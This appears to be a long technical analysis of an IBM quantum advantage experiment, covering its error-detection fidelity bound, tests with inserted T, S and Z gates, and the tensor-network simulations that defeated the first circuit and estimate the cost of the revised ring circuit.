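Error detection cannot scale indefinitely, because even perfect checks can only select runs in which every gate succeeded, and the share of such runs falls exponentially with the number of gates. On the revised circuit, multiplying the acceptance rate of 0.0383% by the corrected fidelity of 0.55 implies that about one run in 5,000 passed the checks with its state intact.

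A circuit with 80 qubits and 91 layers has about 1.56 times as many gates. At the same error rates, the share of good runs would be roughly 1/5,000 raised to the power 1.56, or one in 600,000. At 3,600 attempts per second, the processor would produce a good sample about every three minutes. Collecting a set of samples like the published one would take about a day, which is still feasible.

Doubling both the width and the depth, to 128 qubits and 146 layers, would quadruple the number of gates. The share of good runs would drop to the fourth power of 1/5,000, about one in 6 × 10¹⁴, and the processor would need more than 5,000 years to produce a single good sample. Better checks would not help, because there would be almost no good runs to find.

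Hardware that halved every error rate would allow only twice as many gates at the same acceptance rate, enough for a circuit about 40% wider and 40% deeper. Running ever larger circuits without a matching improvement in hardware would require correcting errors during the run.

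## Further measurements that test the accuracy bound

Theorem S1 sets the same limit on the loss of fidelity for any number of Z rotations in the permitted places, at any angles. The team could therefore test the theorem on easier versions of the revised circuit, where they could still measure fidelity. Each version's fidelity should be at most about 0.01 lower than that of the plain Clifford circuit.

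The researchers ran these tests in two sessions on the same processor. In the first, they measured 80 stabilizers for each version to get precise fidelities. In the second, they used only 40 operators per version but tried more levels of doping, choosing the 5 or 75 places at random.

| Session | Gates inserted | Method | Fidelity | Corrected for misread bits | Runs kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
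| 1 | none | direct | 0.38(1) | 0.55(2) | 0.0383(7) |
| 1 | 314 Z | direct | 0.38(1) | 0.54(2) | 0.0377(6) |
| 1 | 314 S | direct | 0.38(1) | 0.55(2) | 0.0379(6) |
| 1 | 314 T | bound only | at least 0.349 | | 0.040(1) |
| 2 | none | direct | 0.38(2) | 0.59(3) | 0.040(1) |
| 2 | 5 S | direct | 0.39(2) | 0.61(3) | 0.041(1) |
| 2 | 5 T | direct | 0.42(2) | 0.64(3) | 0.0405(5) |
| 2 | 75 S | direct | 0.42(2) | 0.65(3) | 0.040(1) |
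| 2 | 75 T | cross-entropy | 0.38(4) | 0.51(5) | 0.040(1) |
| 2 | 314 S | direct | 0.40(2) | 0.61(3) | 0.042(1) |
| 2 | 314 T | bound only | at least 0.335 | | 0.042(1) |

### S and Z gates in all 314 places

An S gate equals two T gates in a row, and a Z gate equals four. Both are Clifford gates, so the team could put one in each of the 314 places and still use direct fidelity estimation.

The Z version is a simple control. The added Z gates only change the signs of some stabilizers, so the team measured the same 80 operators as before and expected the same fidelity. The S version is a stricter test because it produces a different stabilizer state. Some faults that were harmless in the original circuit now ruin the state, as in the one-qubit example where two T gates in a row reduced the fidelity to 0. The S version would also reveal noise that matched the original circuit's stabilizers.

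In the first session, the plain, Z and S versions all had a fidelity of 0.38(1). The difference between two such values has a standard error of about 0.014, so a loss of 0.03 would probably have been visible. An average Z error rate of only about 0.03% per inserted gate could have caused that loss. The matching fidelities are useful evidence because the checks cannot detect Z errors at those locations.

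Changing the stabilizers in the S test can make harmless faults harmful and harmful faults harmless, and the two effects may partly cancel in the average. Equal fidelities are therefore consistent with the claim that both changes are rare, but do not prove it.

### Five T gates

With even a few T gates, the target state is no longer a stabilizer state, and direct fidelity estimation becomes more complicated. A perfect stabilizer state gives +1 or −1 for each of its stabilizers and 0 for every other Pauli operator. With T gates, more operators have nonzero values, many of them between 0 and 1.

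The team therefore drew each operator *P* with a probability proportional to the square of its ideal value, and divided the measured value by the ideal one:

F = average of ⟨P⟩_measured / ⟨P⟩_ideal

Applying a T gate to the plus state produces a state with ideal values of 1 for the identity, 0.71 each for X and Y, and 0 for Z. The method picks the identity half the time, and X and Y a quarter of the time each. If a Z error occurs in 20% of the runs, the measured values of X and Y shrink to 0.6 of their ideal values. The estimate is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.8, which is the correct fidelity because a Z error makes this state orthogonal to the ideal one.

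For 64 qubits there are 4⁶⁴ Pauli operators, too many to list, so the team's program built each operator one qubit at a time, using a classical simulation to calculate the probabilities of X, Y, Z or nothing for the next qubit. The simulated circuit contains two copies of the original circuit and two of its reverse, so it has 20 T gates when the original has 5. For an original with 75 T gates it would have 300, far more than the team's simulator could handle.

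Small values also take more runs to measure. If all five T gates split an operator, its value can fall to about 0.18, and measuring it to the same relative precision then takes 32 times as many runs as measuring a stabilizer. The team used 35 million runs for this test, compared with 5 million for each of the second session's stabilizer tests.

The result was 0.42(2), slightly above the 0.38(2) for the plain circuit. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The theorem also allows a real increase, since T gates can make some faults less harmful.

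### Seventy-five T gates

For 75 T gates the team switched to cross-entropy benchmarking, which needs enough T gates but not too many.

Without T gates, all 2⁶⁴ bitstrings are equally likely, so a perfect machine and a broken one both score 0. Adding about as many T gates as there are qubits is enough to bring the probabilities close to the Porter–Thomas distribution, the exponential distribution typical of random circuits. The team confirmed this on a 70-qubit circuit with 75 T gates.

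With many more T gates, calculating the probabilities takes too much computation. The team used QuiZX, a program that breaks a circuit with T gates into many Clifford circuits and adds up their contributions. It can handle up to about 80 T gates, though the hardest cases take days.

The quantum processor took 856 seconds to complete 3 million runs, of which 1,197 passed the checks. Calculating the probability of one of the resulting bitstrings took an average of 54,041 seconds, or 15 hours, on 56 processor threads. For all 1,197, that comes to about 18,000 hours, or a million thread-hours, which the team spread over a cluster. This was feasible for a test, but the same program would need too much computation for circuits with many more T gates.

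The score was 0.38(4), close to the fidelity of 0.38(2) that direct estimation gave for the plain circuit. The two values agree less well than they appear to, because misread bits affect the methods differently. A misread qubit can turn a result of +1 into −1 in direct estimation. In cross-entropy benchmarking, it replaces the correct bitstring with one whose probability is practically unrelated, so the run contributes about 0 on average. The same readout errors therefore lower the cross-entropy score less than they lower the directly estimated fidelity.

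On the processor's 64 data qubits, the average chance of a misread bit was 0.43% at the start of the first session. The chance of reading all 64 correctly is then

(1 − 0.0043)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.76

while a typical stabilizer's value shrinks to about 0.66 of its true size. An earlier IBM experiment with 70 qubits, which Qiu and colleagues also analysed, shows a gap in the expected direction. It had no T gates inside the circuit and measured the qubits in non-Clifford directions instead. Its cross-entropy score was 0.466(31), compared with a directly estimated fidelity of 0.37(2).

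To compare the methods fairly, the team multiplied the cross-entropy score by the ratio of the two readout factors. Judging by the published figures, the 0.38 for 75 T gates appears to be the score before this adjustment, which would lower it to about 0.33. Equivalently, removing the effect of misread bits from both methods gives 0.51(5) for 75 T gates and 0.59(3) for the plain circuit. The difference of 0.08 is about 1.4 standard errors, so it is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss much larger than 0.01.

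The version with 75 S gates had a corrected fidelity of 0.65(3), which is 0.14 higher than with 75 T gates, or about 2.4 standard errors. The team reports that the 95% confidence intervals for all the pairwise differences include zero, which is true of the uncorrected figures but not of this corrected pair. One gap of this size among 15 possible comparisons is not alarming. The correction also assumes that qubits are misread independently, and cross-entropy only tracks fidelity if the noise is well scrambled. Still, the 75-T test is weaker support for the bound than the matching values of 0.38 suggest.

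### Acceptance rates and drift

The share of accepted runs was nearly the same in every version, as it should be if the T gates are noiseless. It ranged from 0.0377% to 0.040% in the first session and from 0.040% to 0.042% in the second. In both sessions, the share was slightly higher for the versions with 314 T gates than for the plain circuit, whereas X or Y errors from the T gates would have lowered it.

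Z errors alone would not change the rate, so the fidelities measured with S and Z gates are the better evidence against them. Together, the rates and fidelities make it unlikely that changing the rotation angles changed the noise much.

In both sessions the acceptance rate fell by more than random variation would explain, which shows that the noise changed over time. The team suspects calibration drift or defects in the chip. During the second session they periodically recalibrated the one-qubit gates, the readout and the electrode voltages, but not the CZ gates, which take the longest. They have not worked out which calibrations would best keep the processor stable.

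The measurements took about 4.9 hours of machine time in the first session and 4.1 in the second, not counting recalibration. The team mixed the versions within each session's 100 small jobs, so the drift should have affected all versions about equally and not biased the comparison much. The running averages of the measured fidelities moved closer together as the team ran more jobs.

The second session had fewer runs per operator, which made the twirling less thorough. For at least one stabilizer, 27 of the 50 sets of random gates had no accepted runs, compared with at most 14 in the first session. This may explain some of the scatter among the second session's fidelities.

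### From 75 to 314 T gates

None of these tests measured the fidelity of the state with 314 T gates. The second session's bound of 0.335 comes from the plain circuit's fidelity. It is lower than 0.349 mainly because the team measured fewer stabilizers and so had a larger statistical error. The second session shows that the plain circuit's result is repeatable, but it is not a second check on the T gates.

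The results at 5 and 75 T gates support a claim about 314 only by extrapolation. In its blog post, IBM criticises earlier experiments for extrapolating too, partly because errors may spread differently in harder circuits. That concern also applies here, because each T gate that a Pauli error meets can turn it into a combination of several Pauli operators.

The criticism applies less strongly to this experiment because Theorem S1 covers any number of T gates, so the tests only have to look for failures of the theorem's assumptions, not establish a trend. But they are not precise enough to confirm the limit of 0.01, which still depends on the theorem and the simulated noise. IBM therefore overstates the result when it calls the experiment "direct evidence" that the computation stays trustworthy as complexity increases. The 75-T test also relies on cross-entropy, the proxy that the new method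 was supposed to replace.

Researchers outside the experiment have since extended the cross-entropy test to the full number of T gates. Qiu and colleagues report a score of 0.390(34) for the 1,389 published bitstrings of the revised circuit, using ideal probabilities from another group's simulation. This is nearly the same as the 0.38(4) for 75 T gates. Because both scores come from the same kind of measurement, their agreement is the most direct evidence that the extra 239 T gates reduced accuracy only slightly. Manabe and colleagues obtained 0.350 for the first circuit's output with a logarithmic version of the score.

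Corrected for misread bits, the cross-entropy score is about 0.51, compared with 0.55(2) for the plain circuit in the same session. On the same scale as the published bound of 0.349, the score is roughly 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.03. It therefore does not independently prove the exact bound, because the true fidelity could be somewhat lower. But the fidelity could hardly be close to zero unless the noise had an unusual structure that inflated the score.

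## How the first circuit was simulated

Hidetaka Manabe and Feng Pan of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Hanfeng Gu of NVIDIA, calculated the ideal probability of every bitstring that IBM had published for the first circuit. IBM had described the computation in its press release as "beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods". In the first version of their paper, Martiel and colleagues had estimated that the task was infeasible for current algorithms, but they expected better methods and hardware to shorten the time.

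### Tensor network contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index and a matrix has two. If an array has *k* indices and each can be 0 or 1, it has 2ᵏ entries. To contract two tensors that share an index, multiply the entries that agree on that index and add up the products over all its values. Matrix multiplication is the most familiar case:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

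A quantum circuit can be written as a network of arrays of numbers. The starting state of each qubit is a list of two numbers, a one-qubit gate is a two-by-two matrix, and a two-qubit gate is an array with four indices, two for the incoming qubits and two for the outgoing ones. To find the amplitude of an output bitstring *x*, the programmer ends each qubit's line with another two-number list that selects a 0 or a 1. Every index now joins two arrays, so contracting the network leaves a single number, the amplitude ⟨x|C|0⟩. Its squared magnitude is the probability p_C(x).

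The order of the contractions does not change the answer, but it can greatly change the amount of work. Suppose *A* and *B* are matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and *v* is a list of 1,000 numbers. Calculating *ABv* takes about a billion multiplications in total if *AB* is calculated first, but only two million if *Bv* is calculated first.

A bad order can also produce arrays too large for any computer to store. The contraction width is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries in the largest array produced. The most obvious order follows the circuit forward in time, layer by layer, and soon needs an array with one index for every qubit. That array holds all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes, so the width is 70.

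### IBM's estimate

Finding the best order is a hard problem in general, so Martiel and colleagues used a search program called cotengra. The best order it found needed an array with 2⁴³ entries, or about 70 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. They also ran the search with a limit of 2³⁰ entries, roughly what fits on one modern graphics processor (GPU). To stay within that limit, the program has to "slice" the network, which means fixing the values of some indices, repeating the contraction for every combination of those values, and adding up the results. Slicing saved memory but increased the total computation.

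The team also tested other kinds of methods. Simulators that extend the Clifford shortcut write the state as a sum of stabilizer states. Martiel and colleagues cite a conjecture that the number of terms must grow at least as fast as 2^(0.228*t*) for *t* T gates, which would give about 10³² terms for 468 T gates. A hybrid method could handle the first 70 T gates with little computation, but each of the remaining 398 would add entanglement that the simulator had to store.

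Another common method represents the state as a chain of arrays, one per qubit, called a matrix product state. It saves memory by discarding small terms, which works well if the two halves of the chain are weakly entangled or if most of the terms are tiny. The IBM circuit is highly entangled and its terms are unusually similar in size, so the fidelity falls quickly as terms are discarded. Martiel and colleagues concluded that storing even the Clifford skeleton's state in this form would take more than the entire memory of Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers.

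These tests were good evidence against the methods they covered. The 2⁴³ figure was weaker evidence, because a contraction order that needs little computation could exist even if a search program fails to find it.

### Sweeping along the line of qubits

Manabe and colleagues started by splitting each CZ gate into two parts, using the identity

CZ = |0⟩⟨0| ⊗ I + |1⟩⟨1| ⊗ Z

A CZ gate applies Z to the second qubit if the first is 1 and does nothing if the first is 0. The gate can therefore be replaced by two small arrays, one on each qubit, that share an index *b*, which is summed over the values 0 and 1. The smallest number of terms in such a sum is the gate's operator Schmidt rank, which is 2 for a CZ gate and can be as high as 4 for other two-qubit gates.

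A circuit with two qubits and one CZ gate shows how this helps. Apply a Hadamard gate to each qubit, then the CZ gate, then another Hadamard gate to each qubit, and ask for the amplitude of the output 00. Each qubit can be treated separately for each value of *b*:

| | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First qubit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second qubit | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 1/2 | 0 |

The amplitude is the sum of the products, 1/2. The calculation never needed the list of all four amplitudes of the two-qubit state.

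In the first circuit, a CZ gate acts on each pair of neighbouring qubits in every second layer, or 35 times in 70 layers. The first qubit on the line has only one neighbour, so it takes part in 35 CZ gates. These have 2³⁵ possible histories, each a string of 35 values of *b*. For each history, the gates on the first qubit give one complex number. An array of these 2³⁵ numbers holds everything about the first qubit that the rest of the calculation needs.

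The program then works along the second qubit's timeline, summing over an old index at each meeting with the first qubit and adding a new one at each meeting with the third. These meetings alternate, so the array stays about the same size. By the end of the timeline, the array's indices describe the meetings between the second and third qubits. The program continues this way, forwards in time along one qubit and backwards along the next, until it finishes the last qubit in the line and only the amplitude remains.

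The simulation works through the circuit qubit by qubit, updating an array of 2³⁵ numbers, whereas an ordinary simulation steps forward in time and updates 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Adding qubits would increase the running time but not the size of the array, so a line of 700 qubits with the same 70 layers would take about ten times as long and use the same amount of memory.

Each small array also has indices that link it to the previous and next gates on its own qubit, and adding the small arrays one at a time could briefly give the large array 36 indices, doubling the memory needed. Manabe and colleagues avoid this by first merging two small arrays wherever necessary. Each has at most three indices and they share one, so the merged array has at most four. Usually, two of these match indices of the large array and disappear in the contraction, and the other two replace them. For circuits with *d* layers,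 where *d* is at least 7 and at most twice the number of qubits, they proved that the contraction width is exactly *d*/2, rounded up.

The sweep can handle the circuit's high entanglement because it fixes the output bitstring in advance and keeps only what it needs to calculate that bitstring's amplitude. A matrix product state has to hold the entire final state, from which any amplitude could be calculated. With the entanglement that Martiel and colleagues estimated, an array in the middle of the chain would have about 2⁶¹ entries. The sweep, however, has to be repeated for every new bitstring.

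### Why the T gates added no cost

A T gate acts on one qubit, so the program can multiply it into a neighbouring array before the sweep begins. In the two-qubit example, a T gate on the first qubit after the CZ gate would change that qubit's entry for *b* = 1 from 1/2 to e^(iπ/4)/2, but the list would still have two entries. The 468 T gates in the large circuit likewise change the values in the arrays but not the number of entries or multiplications, so putting a T gate in every possible place would not have slowed the simulation.

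The circuit was much easier to simulate because it used CZ gates. If it had used two-qubit gates of rank 4 instead, each meeting would have had four possible values, and the sweep would have needed a width of 69. Manabe and colleagues estimate that the simulation would then have taken about 2³⁵ times as many operations.

This weakness of CZ gates was already known. Markov, Fatima and colleagues (2018) used the same identity in *Quantum Supremacy Is Both Closer and Farther than It Appears* to cut a circuit into two blocks of qubits, where each CZ gate across the cut doubled the running time. They found that replacing CZ gates with iSWAP gates, which exchange the states of two qubits and add a phase, made simulation much harder. However, IBM could not have switched to just any gate of rank 4, because most are not Clifford gates and would have broken the error checks. A suitable Clifford gate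 might take several CZ gates to build on hardware that does not provide it directly.

As Manabe and colleagues acknowledge, contracting a circuit sideways was not a new idea either. Boixo, Isakov and colleagues had noted in *Characterizing Quantum Supremacy in Near-Term Devices* (2016) that the computation needed to simulate a line of qubits grows exponentially, with an exponent proportional to the smaller of the depth and the number of qubits. IBM's circuit had 70 qubits and a depth of 70. For alternating layers of CZ gates, the constant of proportionality is one-half when sweeping sideways, which reduced the largest array from 2⁷⁰ entries to 2³⁵.

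### The smallest possible array

Manabe and colleagues also checked whether any other order could do better than the sweep. Their network can be drawn on a flat sheet with no lines crossing, and for such networks an algorithm called Ratcatcher can efficiently decide whether an order with a given width exists. They applied it to 70 qubits at depths from 10 to 70 in steps of 10, and in every case it ruled out all widths smaller than the sweep's.

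Manabe and colleagues also ran cotengra. At small and medium depths, it sometimes found orders that took slightly fewer operations than the sweep. At 70 layers, its best order was much worse in both memory and operations, because the regular pattern is hard to find by trial and error. The sweep's largest array has 256 times fewer entries than the one IBM's search had found, although they warn that the two groups may not have prepared their networks and counted memory in exactly the same way.

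The certified minimum means that contracting this network without slicing requires an array of at least 2³⁵ entries. Slicing a network of this shape takes much more computation. Manabe and colleagues estimated that 1,024 NVIDIA H100 GPUs with pooled memory could handle at most 86 layers of a CZ circuit on an open line in a day. At 87 layers, the largest array no longer fits in memory, and slicing it to fit produces 262,144 separate contractions even for a circuit with only 44 qubits. They estimated that computing one amplitude would then take about 739 days.

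The certificate does not set a lower bound on how hard the circuit is to simulate. Without its T gates, the circuit would have a network of the same shape, and therefore the same minimum width, yet a laptop could simulate it by tracking stabilizers. Ratcatcher uses only the connections between the arrays, not the numbers in them. A method that uses those numbers, rewrites the circuit or gives an approximate answer could need less memory. The certificate also covers only the size of the largest array, so an order with fewer operations may exist.

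### The calculation on 256 GPUs

The largest array has 2³⁵ entries of eight bytes each:

2³⁵ × 8 bytes = 2³⁸ bytes = 256 GiB

The array takes up about 275 billion bytes, which is too much for one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them can hold it together, with 32 GiB of the array on each and the remaining memory used for temporary data and the numbers that the GPUs exchange. IBM had based its limit of 2³⁰ entries on the assumption that each contraction must fit on a single GPU. Spreading one array over eight GPUs removed the need for slicing.

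Manabe and colleagues first tested their program on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which was enough for 70 qubits and up to 60 layers. They used these tests to check the effect of rounding, since the program stored each complex number in eight bytes, which gives only about seven digits of precision. For up to 56 layers, they could repeat the calculation with 16 bytes per number. The resulting probability distributions differed by less than one part in a million, far too little to affect the comparison with IBM's data.

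The simulation of the full circuit used 32 computers with eight H100 GPUs each. Each computer worked independently on its own share of IBM's 2,051 bitstrings. Thirty-one processed 64 each, and the last processed 67. The first contraction on each computer took an average of 55 seconds because it included software setup, and later ones averaged 32 seconds. The longest job took 37 minutes and 16 seconds, so the 256 GPUs used about 159 GPU-hours in total.

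Each contraction produced 256 amplitudes, because the program fixed the first 62 bits of a bitstring and left the last eight open, giving one amplitude for each of their 2⁸ combinations. Manabe and colleagues proved that leaving up to 17 bits open does not increase the width for this circuit, and leaving only a few open adds little computation. Only one amplitude in each batch belonged to a bitstring that IBM had published. The others are useful for generating new samples.

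### The time needed for sampling

The 37.3-minute run calculated the probabilities of bitstrings that IBM's machine had already produced. A classical computer that replaced the machine would instead have to generate its own bitstrings.

One way to sample bitstrings is rejection sampling, which Markov and colleagues adapted to random circuits. The program picks a bitstring at random, calculates its probability, and keeps it with a chance proportional to that probability. About nine in ten candidates are rejected, so each sample takes about ten contractions. Calculating amplitudes in batches avoids most of this waste. The program picks the first 62 bits at random, calculates the amplitudes for all 256 choices of the last eight, and draws one of the 256 strings according to their probabilities. Each contraction then yields one sample. This method is slightly inexact because it treats all choices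 of the first 62 bits as equally likely, but the total variation distance from the ideal distribution is about 0.025.

A fair comparison must also allow for the machine's errors. Villalonga, Boixo and colleagues (2019), in *A flexible high-performance simulator for verifying and benchmarking quantum circuits*, describe the output of a noisy random circuit with fidelity *f* as a mixture:

ρ = f |C⟩⟨C| + (1 − f) I/2ⁿ

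The first term is the ideal state, and the second is pure noise, which gives every bitstring the same probability. A classical program can therefore draw a fraction *f* of its samples from the ideal distribution and the rest uniformly at random.

Manabe and colleagues used IBM's bound of 0.284 as the fidelity to match. To reach it, 28.4% of the 2,051 samples, or 583 when rounded up, must be computed by contraction, and the other 1,468 can be random. The 583 contractions would take about 5.2 hours on one computer with eight H100s. With all 32 computers, each would do at most 19 contractions, one at the slower starting speed and 18 at the normal speed. This would take about 10.6 minutes, compared with 16.1 minutes on IBM's processor.

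The 10.6 minutes is a projection, since the team did not carry out this sampling run. It is a safe projection because the run would consist of contractions that the team had already timed more than 2,000 times. The choice of fidelity affects the estimate more. The 10.6 minutes is based on the lower bound, but the bitstrings scored somewhat higher, at 0.350, when Manabe and colleagues tested them. Matching that score would take 719 contractions, or about 12.7 minutes at the measured speeds, which is still less than IBM's sampling time.

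Noise reduced the work much more in earlier simulations. Kalachev, Panteleev and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity*, needed a fidelity of only 0.2% to match Google's 53-qubit processor, which reduced their work about 500-fold. IBM's higher fidelity allowed only a 3.5-fold reduction. The first circuit could be simulated because an exact amplitude took little computation, not because the machine was noisy.

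### Scoring IBM's bitstrings

With the ideal probabilities in hand, Manabe and colleagues could test the output of the hard circuit directly. They used a logarithmic form of cross-entropy benchmarking, which Boixo and colleagues had introduced for random circuits:

log-XEB = γ + n ln 2 + (average of ln p_C(x) over the observed strings)

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and *n* is the number of qubits. The constants are chosen so that random bits score 0 and a perfect machine scores 1. They come from the Porter–Thomas distribution, in which the share of bitstrings with a probability above z/2ⁿ is e^(−z). For strings picked uniformly at random, the average of ln p_C(x) is −(n ln 2 + γ). A perfect machine produces likelier strings more often, which raises the average by exactly 1.

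For 70 qubits, the average log probability is −49.10 for random strings and −48.10 for perfect samples. IBM's 2,051 strings averaged −48.75, which gives a score of 0.350, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.298 to 0.403.

The score is 13 standard errors above zero, which random bits would almost never reach, so it rules them out as the source of the published strings. The fidelity certificate alone could not do this.

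Treating the score as an estimate of the fidelity also assumes that the ideal probabilities follow the Porter–Thomas distribution and that a faulty run produces an effectively random string. The confidence interval treats the bitstrings as independent draws, although the processor's noise drifted during the experiment. The spread of the data is consistent with a mixture of 35% ideal strings and 65% random ones, which would give a standard error of about 0.027. Manabe and colleagues measured 0.0269.

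The interval lies entirely above IBM's bound of 0.284, but the two are not on the same scale, because misread bits lower a directly estimated fidelity more than they lower a cross-entropy score. Correcting for misread bits raised the first circuit's Clifford fidelity from 0.32 to 0.57. If all qubits were equally likely to be misread, this change implies an error rate of roughly 0.55% per qubit, which would leave about 68% of the bitstrings free of misread bits. On the bound's scale, the score of 0.350 becomes about 0.29, with a standard error of 0.02. This agrees with the bound but is too close to it to confirm that the fidelity was above 0.284.

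Even so, the agreement is valuable evidence for the certificate, because Manabe and colleagues arrived at nearly the same accuracy using different data (the output of the hard circuit) and different assumptions about the noise.

### What became of the two claims

Calculating the circuit's ideal probabilities classically supported the accuracy claim, because a cross-entropy score requires those probabilities. It also refuted the claim that the circuit was hard to sample from classically, because anyone who can calculate the probabilities for this circuit can also sample from it. The first circuit therefore no longer demonstrates quantum advantage, but it remains a useful test of the fidelity certificate at full size.

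IBM had written in its blog post on the day of the announcement that declaring quantum advantage "opens the results to a new level of scrutiny". Martiel and colleagues accepted the outcome. The supplement to their revised paper reports the cost of the simulation and uses the simulation's score as independent support for the bound of 0.284. The simulation also led them to redesign the experiment. The new circuit joins the two ends of the line into a ring, so the sweep has no end qubit to start from.

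## Estimated cost of simulating the revised circuit

Closing the line into a ring prevented the sweep used to simulate the first circuit from working. Manabe and colleagues estimated that their method would need about 10^25.9 operations to compute a single amplitude of the revised circuit, which would take 1,024 H100 GPUs more than a thousand years. This estimate was valid only for that method. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues sampled from the circuit using a different method, which exploits a weakness that the ring did not remove.

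### Why a ring is harder than a line

On an open line with 70 layers, the sweep needs an array with only 35 indices, because it starts at an end qubit with a single neighbour. On a ring, every qubit has two neighbours and takes part in a CZ gate in every layer. Wherever the sweep starts, its first array has 70 indices, 35 for each neighbour. As the program moves around the ring, it can update one set of 35 but must keep the other until it returns to the starting point. The array therefore has about 2⁷⁰ entries for most of the calculation, as many as a plain list of all the amplitudes.

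In general, the contraction width for a ring is the number of qubits or the number of layers, whichever is smaller. Manabe and colleagues checked this with Ratcatcher, the algorithm that had certified the width for the open line, and found no smaller width for any ring they tested. With 70 qubits and 70 layers, the figures for one amplitude are:

| | Entries in the largest array | Total operations |
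|---|---|---|
| Open line | 2^35 | 2^48.2 |
| Ring | 2^70 | 2^83.2 |
| Ring cut open by slicing | 2^35 | 2^83.2 |

The program cuts the ring open by slicing, which means fixing the indices of all 35 CZ gates between one pair of neighbours. This leaves an open line, which the sweep can handle in 256 GiB of memory. But there are 2³⁵ ways to fix the indices, so the program has to repeat the calculation about 34 billion times and add up the results.

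Joining the ends of the line to form a ring makes the circuit harder to simulate but adds only one CZ gate to every other layer, provided the chip connects the two end qubits directly. For wide circuits, Manabe and colleagues estimate that 1,024 H100s could calculate an amplitude within a day for up to 86 layers on an open line, but only about 53 on a ring.

### From operations to years

The revised circuit has 64 qubits and 73 layers. Manabe and colleagues put the cost of one amplitude at 10^25.93, or about 8.5 × 10²⁵, operations. They do not convert this into a running time, but they do estimate the speed of 1,024 H100s working together on one contraction, at 1.81 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This allows for a 90% loss of speed when so many GPUs have to exchange data. Dividing the two gives

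8.5 × 10²⁵ / 1.81 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 1,500 years

Multiplying two complex numbers and adding the result to a total takes a GPU eight real-number operations (four multiplications and four additions), but the division counts this as one operation. If the quoted speed refers to real-number operations, the estimate is about 12,000 years.

The simulation of the first circuit, in which eight H100s took 32 seconds for a contraction of about 2^48.2 operations, provides a rough check. With the same efficiency, 128 such groups would need about 2,000 years to compute one amplitude of the revised circuit. Matching IBM's 1,389 samples at the certified fidelity of 0.349 would take 485 contractions. At 1.81 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, these would take at least 700,000 years.

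IBM's team had also run the search program cotengra on the revised circuit. The best order it found needed an array with 2⁷¹ entries. A plain list of the amplitudes has only 2⁶⁴ entries, so the program had missed an obvious order that needs 128 times less memory. The 2⁷¹ figure is therefore not evidence of how hard the circuit is to simulate.

### What blocks the other known methods

Martiel and colleagues examined the main alternatives in the supplement to their paper. The obstacles they found are of very different kinds:

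| Method | What it exploits | Obstacle in the revised circuit | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State vector | nothing | 2⁶⁴ amplitudes | exact count |
| Matrix product state | weak entanglement, or many negligible terms | strong entanglement, terms of similar size | proved without T gates, tested numerically with them |
| Stabilizer decomposition | few T gates | about 10^21.5 terms | conjecture |
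| Hybrid of the last two | few T gates beyond one per qubit | 250 T gates too many | exact count, extrapolated running time |
| Noise-based | high error rates | error rate of about 0.04% per gate | numerical test |
| Replacing T gates | low target fidelity | only about five replaceable gates | test on small circuits |
| Rank-width | simple connections between parts of a graph | no cut below 27 found | failed search |

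Even the proved limits each apply to only one method, so none of them is a lower bound on the work an arbitrary classical program would need.

A state vector simulation stores every amplitude. At eight bytes each, 2⁶⁴ amplitudes fill about 148 million terabytes, which rules the method out.

Matrix product states rely on discarding small terms, but in a stabilizer state all the terms are the same size. If the two halves of the chain share *S* bits of entanglement there are 2^*S* terms, and keeping χ of them gives a fidelity of at most

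F = χ/2^*S*

For 64 qubits, *S* can be as high as 32. At that value, a fidelity of 0.38 requires about 1.6 billion terms, and one array in the middle of the chain would have 5 × 10¹⁸ entries. T gates make some terms smaller, so the formula no longer applies exactly. But in tests with 14 qubits, the terms shrank much more slowly than in circuits with fully random one-qubit gates, so discarding them still greatly reduced the fidelity.

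Strong entanglement can also make sampling easier, as in IBM's earlier 70-qubit experiment, which had no T gates inside the circuit. According to Qiu and colleagues, IBM's team had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10²⁵ seconds for it. Qiu and colleagues sampled from the circuit exactly, using eight GPUs to produce as many samples in 1,265 seconds as IBM's processor had produced in 1,950.

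The simulation method uses the fact that measuring one qubit of a Bell state gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and determines the state of the other qubit. The 70-qubit state splits into two maximally entangled halves of 35 qubits each. A program can therefore choose the 35 output bits of one half at random, then calculate the state of the other half, which has only 2³⁵ amplitudes. This method does not work for the revised circuit because T gates inside the circuit destroy the structure that the method relies on.

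The number of terms in a stabilizer decomposition grows with the number of T gates and does not depend on entanglement. With 314 T gates, the conjectured minimum is 2^(0.228 × 314), or about 10^21.5 terms. Actual programs scale worse than this minimum. The running time of QuiZX, the fastest program IBM's team tried, doubled for about every three T gates added. At that rate, a bitstring probability that took 15 hours with 75 T gates would take more than 10^20 years with 314.

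Even a proof of the conjecture would not apply to other kinds of methods, such as the sweep that simulated the first circuit despite its 468 T gates.

Martiel and colleagues judged each method by the work needed to calculate one output probability, since sampling usually takes many such calculations. *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals* (2026) introduces T-by-T sampling, which draws an exact sample using two amplitude calculations per T gate, or 628 for the revised circuit. The standard method chooses the output bits one at a time and has to evaluate circuits with twice as many T gates. With T-by-T sampling, anyone who can quickly calculate amplitudes of such circuits can also sample from them fairly quickly.

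Hybrid methods use Clifford gates to remove as much entanglement as possible and store the rest in a matrix product state. A T gate in the middle of a circuit is equivalent to a rotation at the start that may involve many qubits. The simulator looks for Clifford gates that concentrate this rotation on a single qubit, where it creates no entanglement. *Classical simulability of Clifford+T circuits with Clifford-augmented matrix product states* (2024) gives a simple algebraic test of how far this will work. On 64 qubits, at most 64 of the rotations can be independent in the sense the test requires.

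The revised circuit reaches that maximum, which leaves 250 T gates that add entanglement. When IBM's team ran the method with a target fidelity of 0.38, the first 64 T gates required almost no computation. After that, the number of terms grew exponentially, and the team expects it to reach its maximum of 2³² by about the 230th T gate.

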